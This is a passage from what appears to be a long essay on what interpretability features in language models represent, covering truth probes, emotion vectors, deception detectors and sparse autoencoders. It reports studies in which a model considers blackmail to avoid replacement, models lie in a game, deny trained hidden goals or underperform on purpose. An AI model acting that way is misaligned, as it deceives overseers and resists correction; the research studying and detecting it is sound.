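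How well truth probes work on each other's data is better evidence of whether they track the same thing than the angle between them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared the two measures in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The ordinary cosine of the angle accounted for 56% of the variation in how well the probes worked on each other's data. A version of the cosine that gives more weight to the directions in which activations vary most accounted for 98%.

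The label "what the era believed" is also uncertain. Many books mention the luminiferous aether, but a language model made up many of the rejected falsehoods for the experiment, so the second probe may respond to familiarity. If it does, the result is evidence that the truth direction does not refer to likelihood, because the truth probe scored familiar falsehoods no higher than unfamiliar ones. Sturgeon and colleagues, however, accept that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood. Their comparison also cannot rule out that the probe tracks what most people believe today, since few people today believe either kind of falsehood.

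### Setting truth against its rivals

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested the candidates more directly, by building three datasets in which truth and one rival always point to opposite answers:

- Likelihood: earlier questions in the prompt have wrong answers, because a scoring rule rewards them, so a wrong answer to the next question is more likely than the right one.
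- Persona belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not say so.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for an answer in a certain format, and only the wrong answer follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model gives either "(13)" or "[11]".

They tested eight existing probes and a new one. The table gives AUROC for three of these probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe follows truth, 0 means it follows the rival, and 0.5 means it follows neither.

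| Training data | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark's statements, as bare text | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, as a chatbot's answers | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The new probe: chatbot answers, with some prompts that demand falsehoods | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, explains how a probe's AUROC for truth can be near 0. If truth and the answer that the task prescribes are the same in every training example, training a probe for one is identical to training a probe for the other, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On examples where the two are opposites, the probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other, so 0.070 for truth means 0.930 for compliance. A score near 0 therefore does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

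"Compliance" may not be the right label either. In the example above, the two answers also have different brackets, and the training data for the probe on bare text contained no instructions. That probe might respond to the format, or more generally to whether a sentence fits its context.

The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so the true answer was neither the compliant nor the likely one. Its perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. The persona test is more informative because nothing in the training data described a character's beliefs. They also tried 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and inserted true and false answers after the same character prompt. The new probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.607 for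 the probe trained on bare text. For these models, some direction separates true answers from false ones regardless of what the character would say. As with the probes for evaluation, this does not show that the older direction referred to truth, since the new probe may read a different feature.

The likelihood test doesn't cover how common a claim is in text generally, because a series of wrong answers changes only what is likely to come next. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that true and false statements become harder to separate as their form departs from the text a model saw in training. This could happen if a direction represented familiarity, meaning how common such statements are in text, but also if it represented truth and the model often failed to recognise a familiar fact in an unfamiliar form.

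### The candidates that remain

Ying and colleagues' results suggest that "truth" is too narrow a label for some of these directions. They trained a separate probe on each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, ethical judgements and facts about fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" therefore gets a similar score to "Water boils at 100°C at sea level", even though the journey is fictional. A better label might be "correct by the relevant standard", which for a claim about a novel is the novel's text.

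The same probes did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when a model had changed its answer to agree with a user and when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all these situations together did well on all of them, so a more general direction exists. It meets the uniformity standard better than any other direction, but it may not meet the standard of use, because the model may not rely on it. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction also reflected agreement with users, which the questions did not test.

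It is especially hard to tell whether a feature represents truth or what the model takes to be true. An oven thermometer that reads 180°C when the oven is at 200°C misrepresents the oven's temperature, and it would be odd to say that it correctly represents its own reading. Similarly, a direction that follows the model's mistakes may still represent truth, but incorrectly, so both interpretations predict the same activations.

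Several results show that the scores depend on what the model has learned. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that a single direction falls further behind a full probe as the share of facts the model cannot produce rises. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a probe needs a third answer, "neither", for statements about which the model has too little information. *Believe It or Not* (2025) applied truth probes to false facts given to models. Encouraging a model to scrutinise its beliefs lowered the scores more for facts supplied in a prompt than for facts taught by fine-tuning. These findings are consistent with a representation of truth that is limited by the model's knowledge.

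Popular misconceptions are a natural way to test whether a feature represents truth or majority belief. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) found activations associated with truthful answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people get wrong. Increasing those activations raised a model's score from about a third to 65%, whereas strengthening a representation of majority belief should have lowered the score. However, they found the activations using questions from the same benchmark, so the result shows that models can distinguish facts from popular errors, but not that Marks and Tegmark's direction does.

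Arithmetic provides another test, because nobody has an opinion about most random sums. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on single-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", and in layer 25 it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. This direction therefore probably does not refer to what most people actually believe. It could still refer to what a person would conclude after checking, the possibility that worried Christiano, Cotra and Xu, because anyone can check a sum like that. Ruling this out would require problems that the model can solve and people cannot. The present probes are poorly suited to such a test, because they already struggle with much easier problems. Probes trained on single-step sums were much less accurate on sums with two or three steps, and training on two-step sums gave an AUROC below 0.65 on three-step sums.

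## Emotion at one point in a text and the lasting state of a speaker

An emotion belongs to someone and, unlike the correctness of a sum, can begin and end within a sentence. Researchers studying a feature labelled "fear" therefore have to establish whose fear it represents and over what stretch of text. The most detailed evidence comes from the study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026.

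### Building an emotion vector

The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics. Their prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be clear. If mₑ is the average for emotion e and m̄ is the average across all the emotions, the raw vector is

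vₑ = mₑ − m̄.

Subtracting m̄ removes what all the stories share, such as being short fiction. To remove other confounds, the researchers took emotionally neutral dialogues and found the directions u₁, u₂, … that account for half of the variation in activations on them. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lies along those directions:

vₑ′ = vₑ − Σ (vₑ · uₖ) uₖ.

Their main findings also held without this last step.

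Banning a word from a story still leaves other surface cues. In two of the five published sample stories for "nervous", the character wipes sweaty palms on jeans. A vector built from such stories might detect stock descriptions of nervous people.

### Changing only the dose

To test for this, the researchers used sentences in which only a number changes. In one, a user says they took a certain amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. The researchers measured how active the vectors were at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

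In another version, the user feels great, reports that the pain has gone and asks for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg made no systematic difference at the digit itself in the early layers, but in later layers it increased the activation of the "terrified" vector, both during the user's message and at the colon. The text contains no fear words or mention of sweaty palms, so these cannot explain the increase.

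However, the result doesn't show that the vector represents fear specifically. The dose changes how much danger the user is in, while the user sounds delighted. The vector could represent the danger, the fear that the situation warrants, or the alarm that the reply is about to express.

### Steering stated preferences

The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They listed 64 activities, asked the model to choose one from every pair, presented in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The "blissful" vector tended to be more active on activities with higher scores (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector on those with lower scores (r = −0.74).

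They then steered with each of 35 vectors while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with the "blissful" vector and about 15% with the "hostile" one. Across the 35 vectors, the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation without steering had predicted preference.

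This is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but the steering was strong enough to change how the model interpreted the options. At a strength of 0.3 relative to the typical size of the activations, the "blissful" vector led the model to call defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used for the preference scores, the model's description of the activity no longer mentioned fraud. The vector might therefore represent how pleasant an activity is rather than how anyone feels about it.

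### Whose emotion, and for how long

The vectors are "local", which is the most important finding for the question of reference. They track the emotion most relevant to the current phrase and what comes next, and do not by themselves keep a record of any character's state.

Some of the evidence comes from eight messages that call for a reply with a different emotional tone from the user's. In one, the user has had chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing. The vectors already reflect the tone of the reply by the colon. Their activity there predicted their activity over the first 20 tokens of the reply (r = 0.87) better than their activity at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

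Further evidence comes from 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions and a later sentence mentions both people again. When the text returned to one person, the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low. If the vectors continuously recorded each person's mood, they would not need to reactivate.

The emotion a model represents at one point in a text can depend on earlier words as well as the current one. When a user described a marriage as going "really hard" or "really good" and then announced an anniversary party in identical words, the later layers still differed during the announcement. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion, but in later layers the activity for the negated version fell almost to zero.

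Sofroniew and colleagues also searched directly for a lasting state. They trained a classifier to identify a speaker's emotion from dialogues in which the speaker showed it, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of these kinds, it chose the correct emotion from 15 options between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents its scores were very low, and the passages that scored highest contained little visible emotion. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. They say a lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe would miss.

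Dialogues with hidden emotions did yield vectors of another kind, which the researchers call "emotion deflection" vectors because they seem to represent the act of not showing an emotion. The vector built from speakers who concealed their anger was active on phrases such as "I am not angry". Steering towards concealed fear made a character who owed money to a violent creditor insist that he was afraid of nothing. These vectors point in quite different directions from the ordinary emotion vectors. Steering with them had little or no effect on a test of misconduct in which the ordinary vectors had large effects.

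### Recovering a state from earlier tokens

A language model doesn't have to carry a character's mood forward, because its attention mechanism can read information stored at earlier tokens when needed. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested how such a lookup works for traits in another model, Qwen3-32B, using lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." A probe could read Alice's trait both from her own tokens and from Bob's. But the model used only Alice's tokens to answer who was tall, since patching them changed its answer and patching Bob's had no effect.

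If emotions work the same way, the model can represent Marta as frightened even though no fear vector stays active. The activations stored at the tokens about her, together with the attention that retrieves them, would represent her lasting fear. A researcher who looked only for a direction active at every token would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented it.

Using probes, Bogdan and Lindsey also found two separate codes for the same trait, one for whoever the text is describing now and one for whoever came just before, so neither code belongs to a particular individual. The model relies on the code for the previous person to identify who came after Alice.

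### The present speaker and the other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar division for emotions. They generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, assigned each speaker an emotion at random, and built separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The vectors for the person's emotion on the person's turns closely resembled those for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns. The vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other speaker's emotion. Replacing the roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same vectors.

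These features are therefore tied to a role in the conversation, much as "I" and "you" refer to different people when the speaker changes. The same "afraid" direction can concern the user in one turn and the assistant in the next, so labeling it "the assistant's fear" would be wrong for about half of a conversation.

The label "other speaker's emotion" may need qualifying. Steering the reply to "Hi, Claude" with the present-speaker vector for fear produced a plea for help, while steering with the other-speaker vector for fear produced the reassurance "You're safe." The other-speaker vector for anger lies closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" and "guilty". That vector may represent the other person's anger, a suitable reaction to it, or both.

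### What "fear" can still refer to

These results narrow down the five candidate referents of the "fear" feature, at least for vectors like these in the later layers.

| Candidate referent | What the results imply |
|---|---|
| The word "afraid" and its relatives | Excluded as the whole content, by the changes in dose and by negation |
| An upcoming expression of fear | Supported, especially at the start of a reply |
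| A character's fear | Supported for the character who matters at that token; a continuous record of the character's state is unlikely |
| The real writer's fear | Open, because every test used text alone |
| A state of the AI assistant | A direction reserved for the assistant is unlikely; whether the assistant has any such state is open |

It is hard to tell whether a vector represents a character's fear or an upcoming expression of fear, because frightened characters usually go on to say or do frightened things. The soldier who jokes before an attack would help separate the two, because he hides his fear. If the hidden-emotion results carry over to his case, the "afraid" vector should be largely inactive during the joke and the fear-deflection vector should be active. That would suggest that the "afraid" vector represents fear only where it is operative, rather than whatever fear the soldier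 has.

The fear vector is active on a user's cheerful message about an overdose, which is evidence that its content doesn't require anyone in the text to be afraid or sound afraid. Someone who thinks the vector refers to a character's fear has to call this activity a mistake or broaden the content to "fear is called for here". The broader content fits more of the results, but it is close in meaning to "danger".

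### Representing an emotion and having one

A vector can represent the concept of fear in a model that has no fear, just as a historian can represent Napoleon's ambition without being ambitious. Sofroniew and colleagues claim that the model has "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on that of people with an emotion and driven by representations of emotion concepts, but they draw no conclusion about whether the model feels anything.

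Their strongest evidence that the model does more than read about emotions comes from a test in which it plays Alex, an email assistant that is about to be replaced. The "desperate" vector was active when an executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret, and when Alex considered blackmailing the executive. Steering the model towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to zero. The researchers used an early version of the model because the released one recognised the test too often. The same vector thus helps represent a character's desperation and produce desperate conduct, which is also what one would expect of an author who writes both characters.

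Goldenberg and Gross argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that the vectors are better described as representations of emotion concepts. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for an episode. In the model, they see only a change in what it writes. They also object that human emotions have no consistent neural signature, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned meaning than an emotion.

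The objection about consistency is weaker than it looks, because averaging over 1,200 stories yields one vector per emotion even if the model represents each case somewhat differently. The point about reorganisation is better but needs testing. A model's weights are fixed while it runs, but its activations determine which earlier tokens it attends to. Researchers could steer the model with the "afraid" vector and measure whether, and for how long, its attention concentrates on threats. On duration, Sofroniew and colleagues had already suggested that persistence may be the wrong test for a system that can recall a state when the state is relevant.

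Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that showing an emotion belongs to the system itself would require evidence from states that track its own operating history and circumstances, beyond the emotion concepts it learned from human text. One of Anthropic's examples comes close. During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active as the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget. But the model was writing about a shortage, and a story about a character running out of money might activate the same vector. Zare's contrasting example is a depleted battery, which limits what a robot can do whether or not anything describes it.

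Zare also holds that an emotion representation can't be accurate or inaccurate, and can only fit a situation well or badly. That is plausible if the emotion is the system's own. But if the vector represents a character's fear, it can be wrong, for example when the novel makes clear that the character is calm.

### Features labelled "deception"

A feature labelled "deception" has the same ambiguity. It may respond to text about deceiving, such as a news report on fraud, or to the model's own attempt to deceive. A company that wants to catch a dishonest model needs a feature of the second kind.

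In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a party game in which a player with a secret role does best by lying about it. Every model lied at least once. In a Gemma model, SAE features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning down deception-related features did not stop the lies, although the same method could stop the model from mentioning bananas. The samples were small, with as few as two games for some models. Still, a player who falsely claims to be a Liberal says nothing about deception, so the result is what one would expect if the labels described a topic.

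*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* reports a more favourable result. The 2025 study pooled 1,598 SAE features whose descriptions contained words like "lie" or "deceit", and trained a classifier on their activity. The classifier detected most of the lies in its test data while flagging only one honest answer in a thousand. The features therefore jointly carry information about lying in those data, but this doesn't show that each label is correct, because training determined how much weight each feature received. A classifier trained on 1,598 randomly chosen features would be a useful comparison.

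Probes have a further confound, because researchers often get models to lie by telling them to. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated lies from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00 when the lies were instructed, but 0.53 to 0.72 when they were not. The detector may therefore be largely detecting an instruction to deceive.

This confound remains even when the answers match. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) learned from pairs in which the model gave the same statement twice, once after a request to play an honest person and once after a request to play a deceptive one. The paper concludes that such probes detect intent. The identical statements rule out differences in the answer's wording, but the requests still differ in the word "deceptive" and in the role they assign.

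Examples that certainly involve deception are also hard to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This includes a poker bluff but not a stick insect's camouflage. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may be closer to the insect. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent with a security breach to hide from the President, it described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When another prompt told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it held to this so firmly that its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie.

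Smith and colleagues add that there may be no single deception feature. A chess program can regularly play a certain kind of attack without representing that attack internally, because it searches for each move separately. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior that the model does not represent.

The best evidence that a probe can track a model's own dishonesty comes from *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tested models trained to have hidden goals. One model's denial of its goal was false when the user was on a company's enterprise tier but honest when the user was on the free tier. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and only 2% of the honest ones. Mentioning a hidden goal cannot explain the difference, since the model denied the same goal in both cases.

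The exception was a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The probe barely detected its denials, with an AUROC of 63%, until the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, which raised the figure to 93%. The researchers conclude that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal without that reminder. They cite other evidence for this and may be right, but the case shows how much assessing a deception probe depends on a prior judgement about what the model believes.

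Even in the successful cases, the probe may track either the model's intent to deceive or something else. The researchers read the probe after asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, so it may track answers that the model represents as false, whether or not the model is trying to mislead anyone. Testing the probe on models that deceive by saying only true things would distinguish these two possibilities. For example, a seller deceives a buyer by truthfully saying that a car passed its last inspection but leaving out that the inspection was nine years ago.

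## Indeterminate content

At least two readings of the "afraid" vector, "danger" and "fear is called for here", fit nearly all of the same test results. Further tests might show which is right. But perhaps nothing about the network or its history makes one reading right rather than the other, in which case no test could decide between them.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic trains a language model to pass patients' messages either to a nurse or to the front desk. Every training message from a patient in danger contains the word "urgent", and no other message does. Training produces a feature that is active on exactly those messages and causes the model to send them to the nurse. After release, one patient writes "Urgent: I need a parking permit", and another describes crushing chest pain without using the word. The feature is active on the parking message and inactive on the chest-pain message,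 which raises the question of whether it ever referred to danger.

### Content fixed by a cause

On one view, a feature's content is determinate once we know its function, even if the candidate contents have always occurred together. Shea illustrates this with a rat in a maze in his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*. One of the rat's place cells fires whenever the rat is at location L, which also has a small black dot on the floor. From L the rat sets off in a certain direction and finds food, which reinforces the behaviour. The cell's activity correlates equally well with the place and the dot. But that direction led to food because the rat was at L, and the dot played no part, so Shea takes the cell to represent the place. He compares the case to weighing scales, where an object's volume usually correlates with its mass but only the mass tips the scales.

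On Shea's view, what the clinic's feature refers to depends on what determined the reward in training. Suppose nurses examined the patients, and the clinic rewarded the model for passing on those who needed care. Danger would then explain why training kept the feature, so the feature would refer to danger, and its activity on the parking message would be an error. If a program had instead rewarded the model for sorting by keyword, the feature would refer to the word, and the same activity would be correct. Every training message gets the same reward under both procedures, so they produce the same network from the same starting point. Shea's view therefore allows two identical features to refer to different things. He accepts a similar consequence for Swampman, who, as Landau and Keren note, would at first have no settled content on his theory.

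In *Content is pragmatic*, the philosopher Frances Egan (2020) objects that Shea reaches a single answer only by preferring simple explanations. The frog's visual state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. All three correlations are objective, and the frog exploits them all. "Food" gives the neatest explanation, she argues, only because the theorist has already described the frog's task as getting food. Shea replies that a thing's blackness does not help a frog survive, however anyone explains the frog's survival.

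Shea seems right about the dot and the blackness, since the rat would still have found the food if the dot had been elsewhere. But he concedes that it may be unclear whether flies or nutritious flying objects are the relevant cause. It would be similarly unclear whether the content is "in danger" or "needs a nurse today".

### No further fact

There may be no fact about which of two inseparable properties a network represents, as Harding allowed. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, also accepts some indeterminacy, arguing that content need only be as determinate as anything else scientists test. For example, several mathematical functions can model the same neurons, but neuroscientists don't conclude that the neurons compute nothing.

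Even when a feature's content is indeterminate, some of its activations can still be errors. If the clinic's feature became active on a birthday greeting from a healthy patient, it would be wrong whether it referred to danger or to the word. Similarly, some people are clearly tall, although no fact settles the exact height that counts as tall. But the indeterminacy is more worrying for the clinic, because borderline cases of "tall" differ by millimetres, while the feature's two possible meanings differ on whether it should be active for a patient with chest pain.

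This view is easy to apply too widely, because a network's wiring can distinguish two conditions that coincide in the training data. Heemskerk retells Neander's argument about "grue", an invented property of things that are either green and seen before 2040 or blue and seen after it. Until 2040, a detector for green and a detector for grue would respond to the same things. But detecting grue requires a clock, so a visual system without one cannot represent it. Similarly, if the clinic's feature receives input only from the token "urgent", it cannot respond to other signs of danger. Indeterminacy is most plausible when neither the training data nor the wiring separates the candidates.

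### Content relative to an explanation

Egan thinks a state's content depends partly on what the researcher wants to explain. She writes in her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that a theorist may interpret the frog's state as "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, as "food" to explain its survival, or as "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works. On this view, an engineer who wants to know why a parking request reached the nurse can say the feature represents the word "urgent", while a manager explaining why the model did so well in training can say it represents danger. Both descriptions rely on the same facts about what the feature correlates with and causes. Egan calls the talk of content a "gloss" on those facts.

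Heemskerk argues that content is sometimes part of the explanation. His example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells in macaques' brains that respond to faces. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape (such as the position of the hairline and eyes) and 25 for its appearance (such as the texture of the skin). Each cell performs the same calculation, multiplying the 50 numbers by its own weights and adding the results. The cells fall into two types, one with large weights on shape and the other with large weights on appearance, and an explanation of how the animal recognises faces has to include this difference.

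Heemskerk, like the maxMI account, limits a cell's content to what earlier stages can detect and later stages can recover. Researchers can often recover more information from a cell than the brain can, but the extra information doesn't explain the animal's behaviour.

These requirements limit the choice of content much more than Egan's frog example suggests. But they don't refute her, because she already includes correlations with distal properties in the explanation and denies only that calling them "content" adds anything. This remaining disagreement has no practical consequences for the clinic, because both philosophers would use the same experiments to test whether later layers can recover danger from the feature or only the presence of a word.

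### Contents without a word

The face cells also show how a state could have determinate content that people have no word for. The shapes of Chang and Tsao's faces varied mainly through one combination of changes in hairline, face width and eye height. The average cell responded to about six such combinations. Heemskerk concludes that the cells represent "shape" in a technical sense and that calling them representations of faces is only a gloss.

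Coelho Mollo and Millière raised the same possibility for AI systems. Grindrod (2026) describes a modest example in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. One feature was automatically labelled as responding to words for physical actions and effort, but it activated most strongly on verbs that apply to a part of the body, as in "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared". That condition takes a phrase to describe, but it is definite. Other features, such as one that counts the steps of a calculation inside the network, may be harder to describe from text.

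An unnamed content is also an easy excuse for a failed label. Someone could say that the clinic's feature refers to whatever the parking message and the training messages have in common, but that claim would fit any result. It becomes testable only when someone states what the messages have in common and predicts the feature's activity on new ones. Chang and Tsao's "shape" is testable because researchers can vary each dimension separately and measure how a cell responds.

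| View | What the clinic's feature refers to | Its activity on the parking message |
|---|---|---|
| Function fixes content | Danger, if nurses' findings determined the reward; the word, if a keyword rule did | An error if it refers to danger; correct if it refers to the word |
| Content is indeterminate | Danger or the word, with no fact about which | Neither correct nor an error |
| Content depends on the explanation | Whichever suits the question someone is asking | An error only for some purposes |
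| People have no word for the content | A condition that someone has yet to describe, such as "asks to be dealt with first" | Correct if the condition covers the message |

### What later behaviour and retraining can show

The feature's activity on the parking message fits all four views, which differ mainly over whether to call it a mistake. The activity is still evidence about the trained network, because the weights did not change between the last training step and the release. The feature was therefore already disposed to respond to the word when there was no danger. Someone who bases content on the network's present workings can treat this as evidence that the feature refers to the word. On Shea's view, it shows only that the feature works badly outside its training conditions, and records of how the clinic assigned rewards would be better evidence of what the feature refers to.

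The clinic could also continue training on messages in which the word and the danger do not occur together, using the nurses' findings. If the feature then began to follow danger, it might refer to danger from then on. This would not show that it had referred to danger before, because the clinic could have trained another copy to follow the word. How much training each copy needs is more informative. If a handful of examples were enough to make the feature follow danger, the network probably already encoded danger somewhere, though perhaps in a different feature. On Buckner's theory, later learning can reveal what a state represented earlier, but he has in mind learners that detect their own errors, whereas here the nurses would supply the answers.

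The feature might also turn out to be half as active on each of the two messages as on the training messages. Suppose the network has one direction for the word, w, and another for danger, d, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. If both are always present with the same strength z, their contribution to the activation is

zw + zd = z(w + d).

An SAE trained only on such messages can rebuild this sum with a single direction, (w + d)/√2. A message with both properties scores about 1.41z along that direction, and a message with only one scores about 0.71z. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, point out that nobody can disentangle two features that always occur together. Here, though, the ambiguity comes from the SAE's training data. The network itself represents the two features separately, so training the SAE on more varied text could resolve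 the ambiguity.

### Is the feature in the network?

All four views assume that the network has the state whose content is in dispute. Egan's view especially depends on this, because she treats vehicles as real but content as relative to people's purposes. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call these two commitments "uneasy bedfellows". Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that a provisional guess about content can help a researcher find a vehicle without being essential to it. SAEs seem to support her answer, since they find directions before anyone labels them, but those directions may depend on the SAE as well as on the network.

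Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs that differ only in their random starting values learn different features from the same data. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Grindrod describes a problem called feature absorption, in which an SAE learns the feature "women's names that aren't Lily" alongside a separate feature for "Lily". Training favours this arrangement because it penalises using several entries at once, and each name then needs only one. A researcher who had labelled the first feature "women's names" might conclude that it misrepresents Lily. But the network itself may treat Lily like any other woman's name, in which case the gap exists only in the dictionary.

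Larger dictionaries can also replace general features with features for specific combinations. In another of Grindrod's examples, a small SAE has five features, for circles, squares, red, blue and green. A larger one might instead have six, one for each combination, such as "red circle" or "blue square". Both dictionaries can describe every coloured shape, so a good reconstruction does not show which set the network uses.

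Peng and colleagues give reasons to be more optimistic. They prove that if activations are sums of a few items from a fixed dictionary, and the inputs contain a rich enough variety of combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations as compactly. Imperfect SAEs should then recover the most common items first and keep them as the dictionary grows. The researchers tested this on two text-embedding models, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

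- In a dictionary of 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072.
- When the dictionaries came from different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was never above 15%.
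- Some splitting reversed itself. A feature for the prefix "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again in the largest ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers let smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest.

These results suggest that many SAE features reflect something stable in the model. However, a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matching directions can still differ considerably. The experiments also varied the size of the dictionary and the data but not the random starting values, so they don't contradict Paulo and Belrose's finding. About three in ten features in the smaller dictionary had no match in at least one larger dictionary, so a claim about what such a feature refers to may apply only to one particular SAE.

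Even a stable feature need not have a unique direction. Every passage about potatoes is also about food, so a "potato" feature is active only when a "food" feature is. If f and p are their directions and F and P their strengths, then for any number λ that is not negative,

Ff + Pp = (F + λP)f + P(p − λf).

Both sides give the same activation, and each feature is active on exactly the same passages in both. But the potato direction is p on the left and p − λf on the right, and steering along these two directions could have different effects. Evidence from use therefore depends on which direction is chosen, and evidence from activating texts cannot settle that choice.

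A feature's stability across SAEs also does not show what it refers to. If the word "urgent" and descriptions of danger occurred together in every collection of text, every SAE could find the same direction combining the two.

### Labels and the other features

A label describes one feature at a time, which is a problem if a feature's content depends on its relations to other features. Grindrod defends such a view, called holism, for word meanings in language models. On this view, two models capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both, even if its coordinates are quite different.

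SAEs seem to offer a rival account in which a word's meaning is a sum of simpler parts, so that "king" is masculine plus royal plus leader. Grindrod doubts that the features are suitable parts. In one model, four features account for most of the activation on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. The one that contributes the most responds to forms of the verb "grow", while the others add, for example, the ending "-ing". Grindrod concludes that features are more like extra words than components of words, and that they belong in the same network of similarities as words. A list of separate labels omits those similarities.

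The argument mainly concerns word meaning, but it suggests a challenge to feature labels. If "fear" gets its content partly from its relations to "danger" and "calm", two features labelled "fear" could differ in content because their neighbours differ.

Someone who treats features as separate units can reply that what a feature refers to may stay the same when its relations to other features change. A chemist and a child associate very different things with gold, yet both use the word to refer to the same metal. Similarly, a feature's neighbours might determine what the model infers from fear without determining that the feature refers to fear. A label could then identify the referent correctly but give little information about the feature's role.

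How much a feature's content depends on other features may also vary between systems. Shea (2021), in a second set of replies on *Representation in Cognitive Science*, discusses three ways a rat's brain could store routes: as a list of connected pairs of places, as chains of places, or as one large map. Only the map is fully holistic. In a language model, researchers could alter the "danger" and "calm" features and check whether the "fear" feature's effects change.

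Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, measured how much can be learned about content from relations alone, using networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He identified which digit an output neuron stood for from the pattern of connections alone, with 100% accuracy in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Accuracy was 38% in networks trained without dropout, compared with 10% by chance, although both kinds of network recognised digits equally well. Relations can carry a lot of information about content, but how much depends on the training method. The possible answers were also limited to ten known digits, and the result does not show that relations could distinguish a digit from the pattern of pixels that usually depicts it.

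### Acting on what is nowhere represented

A model may also behave as though it represents something when no internal state stands for it. Daniel Dennett argued in *Styles of Mental Representation* that a system's knowledge can be tacit, meaning that the system is disposed to act in certain ways but has no separate state that encodes the knowledge. In the chess program AlphaZero, for example, the neural network explicitly represents some facts about the position, but the reason for choosing a move may exist only in the search through possible continuations as a whole.

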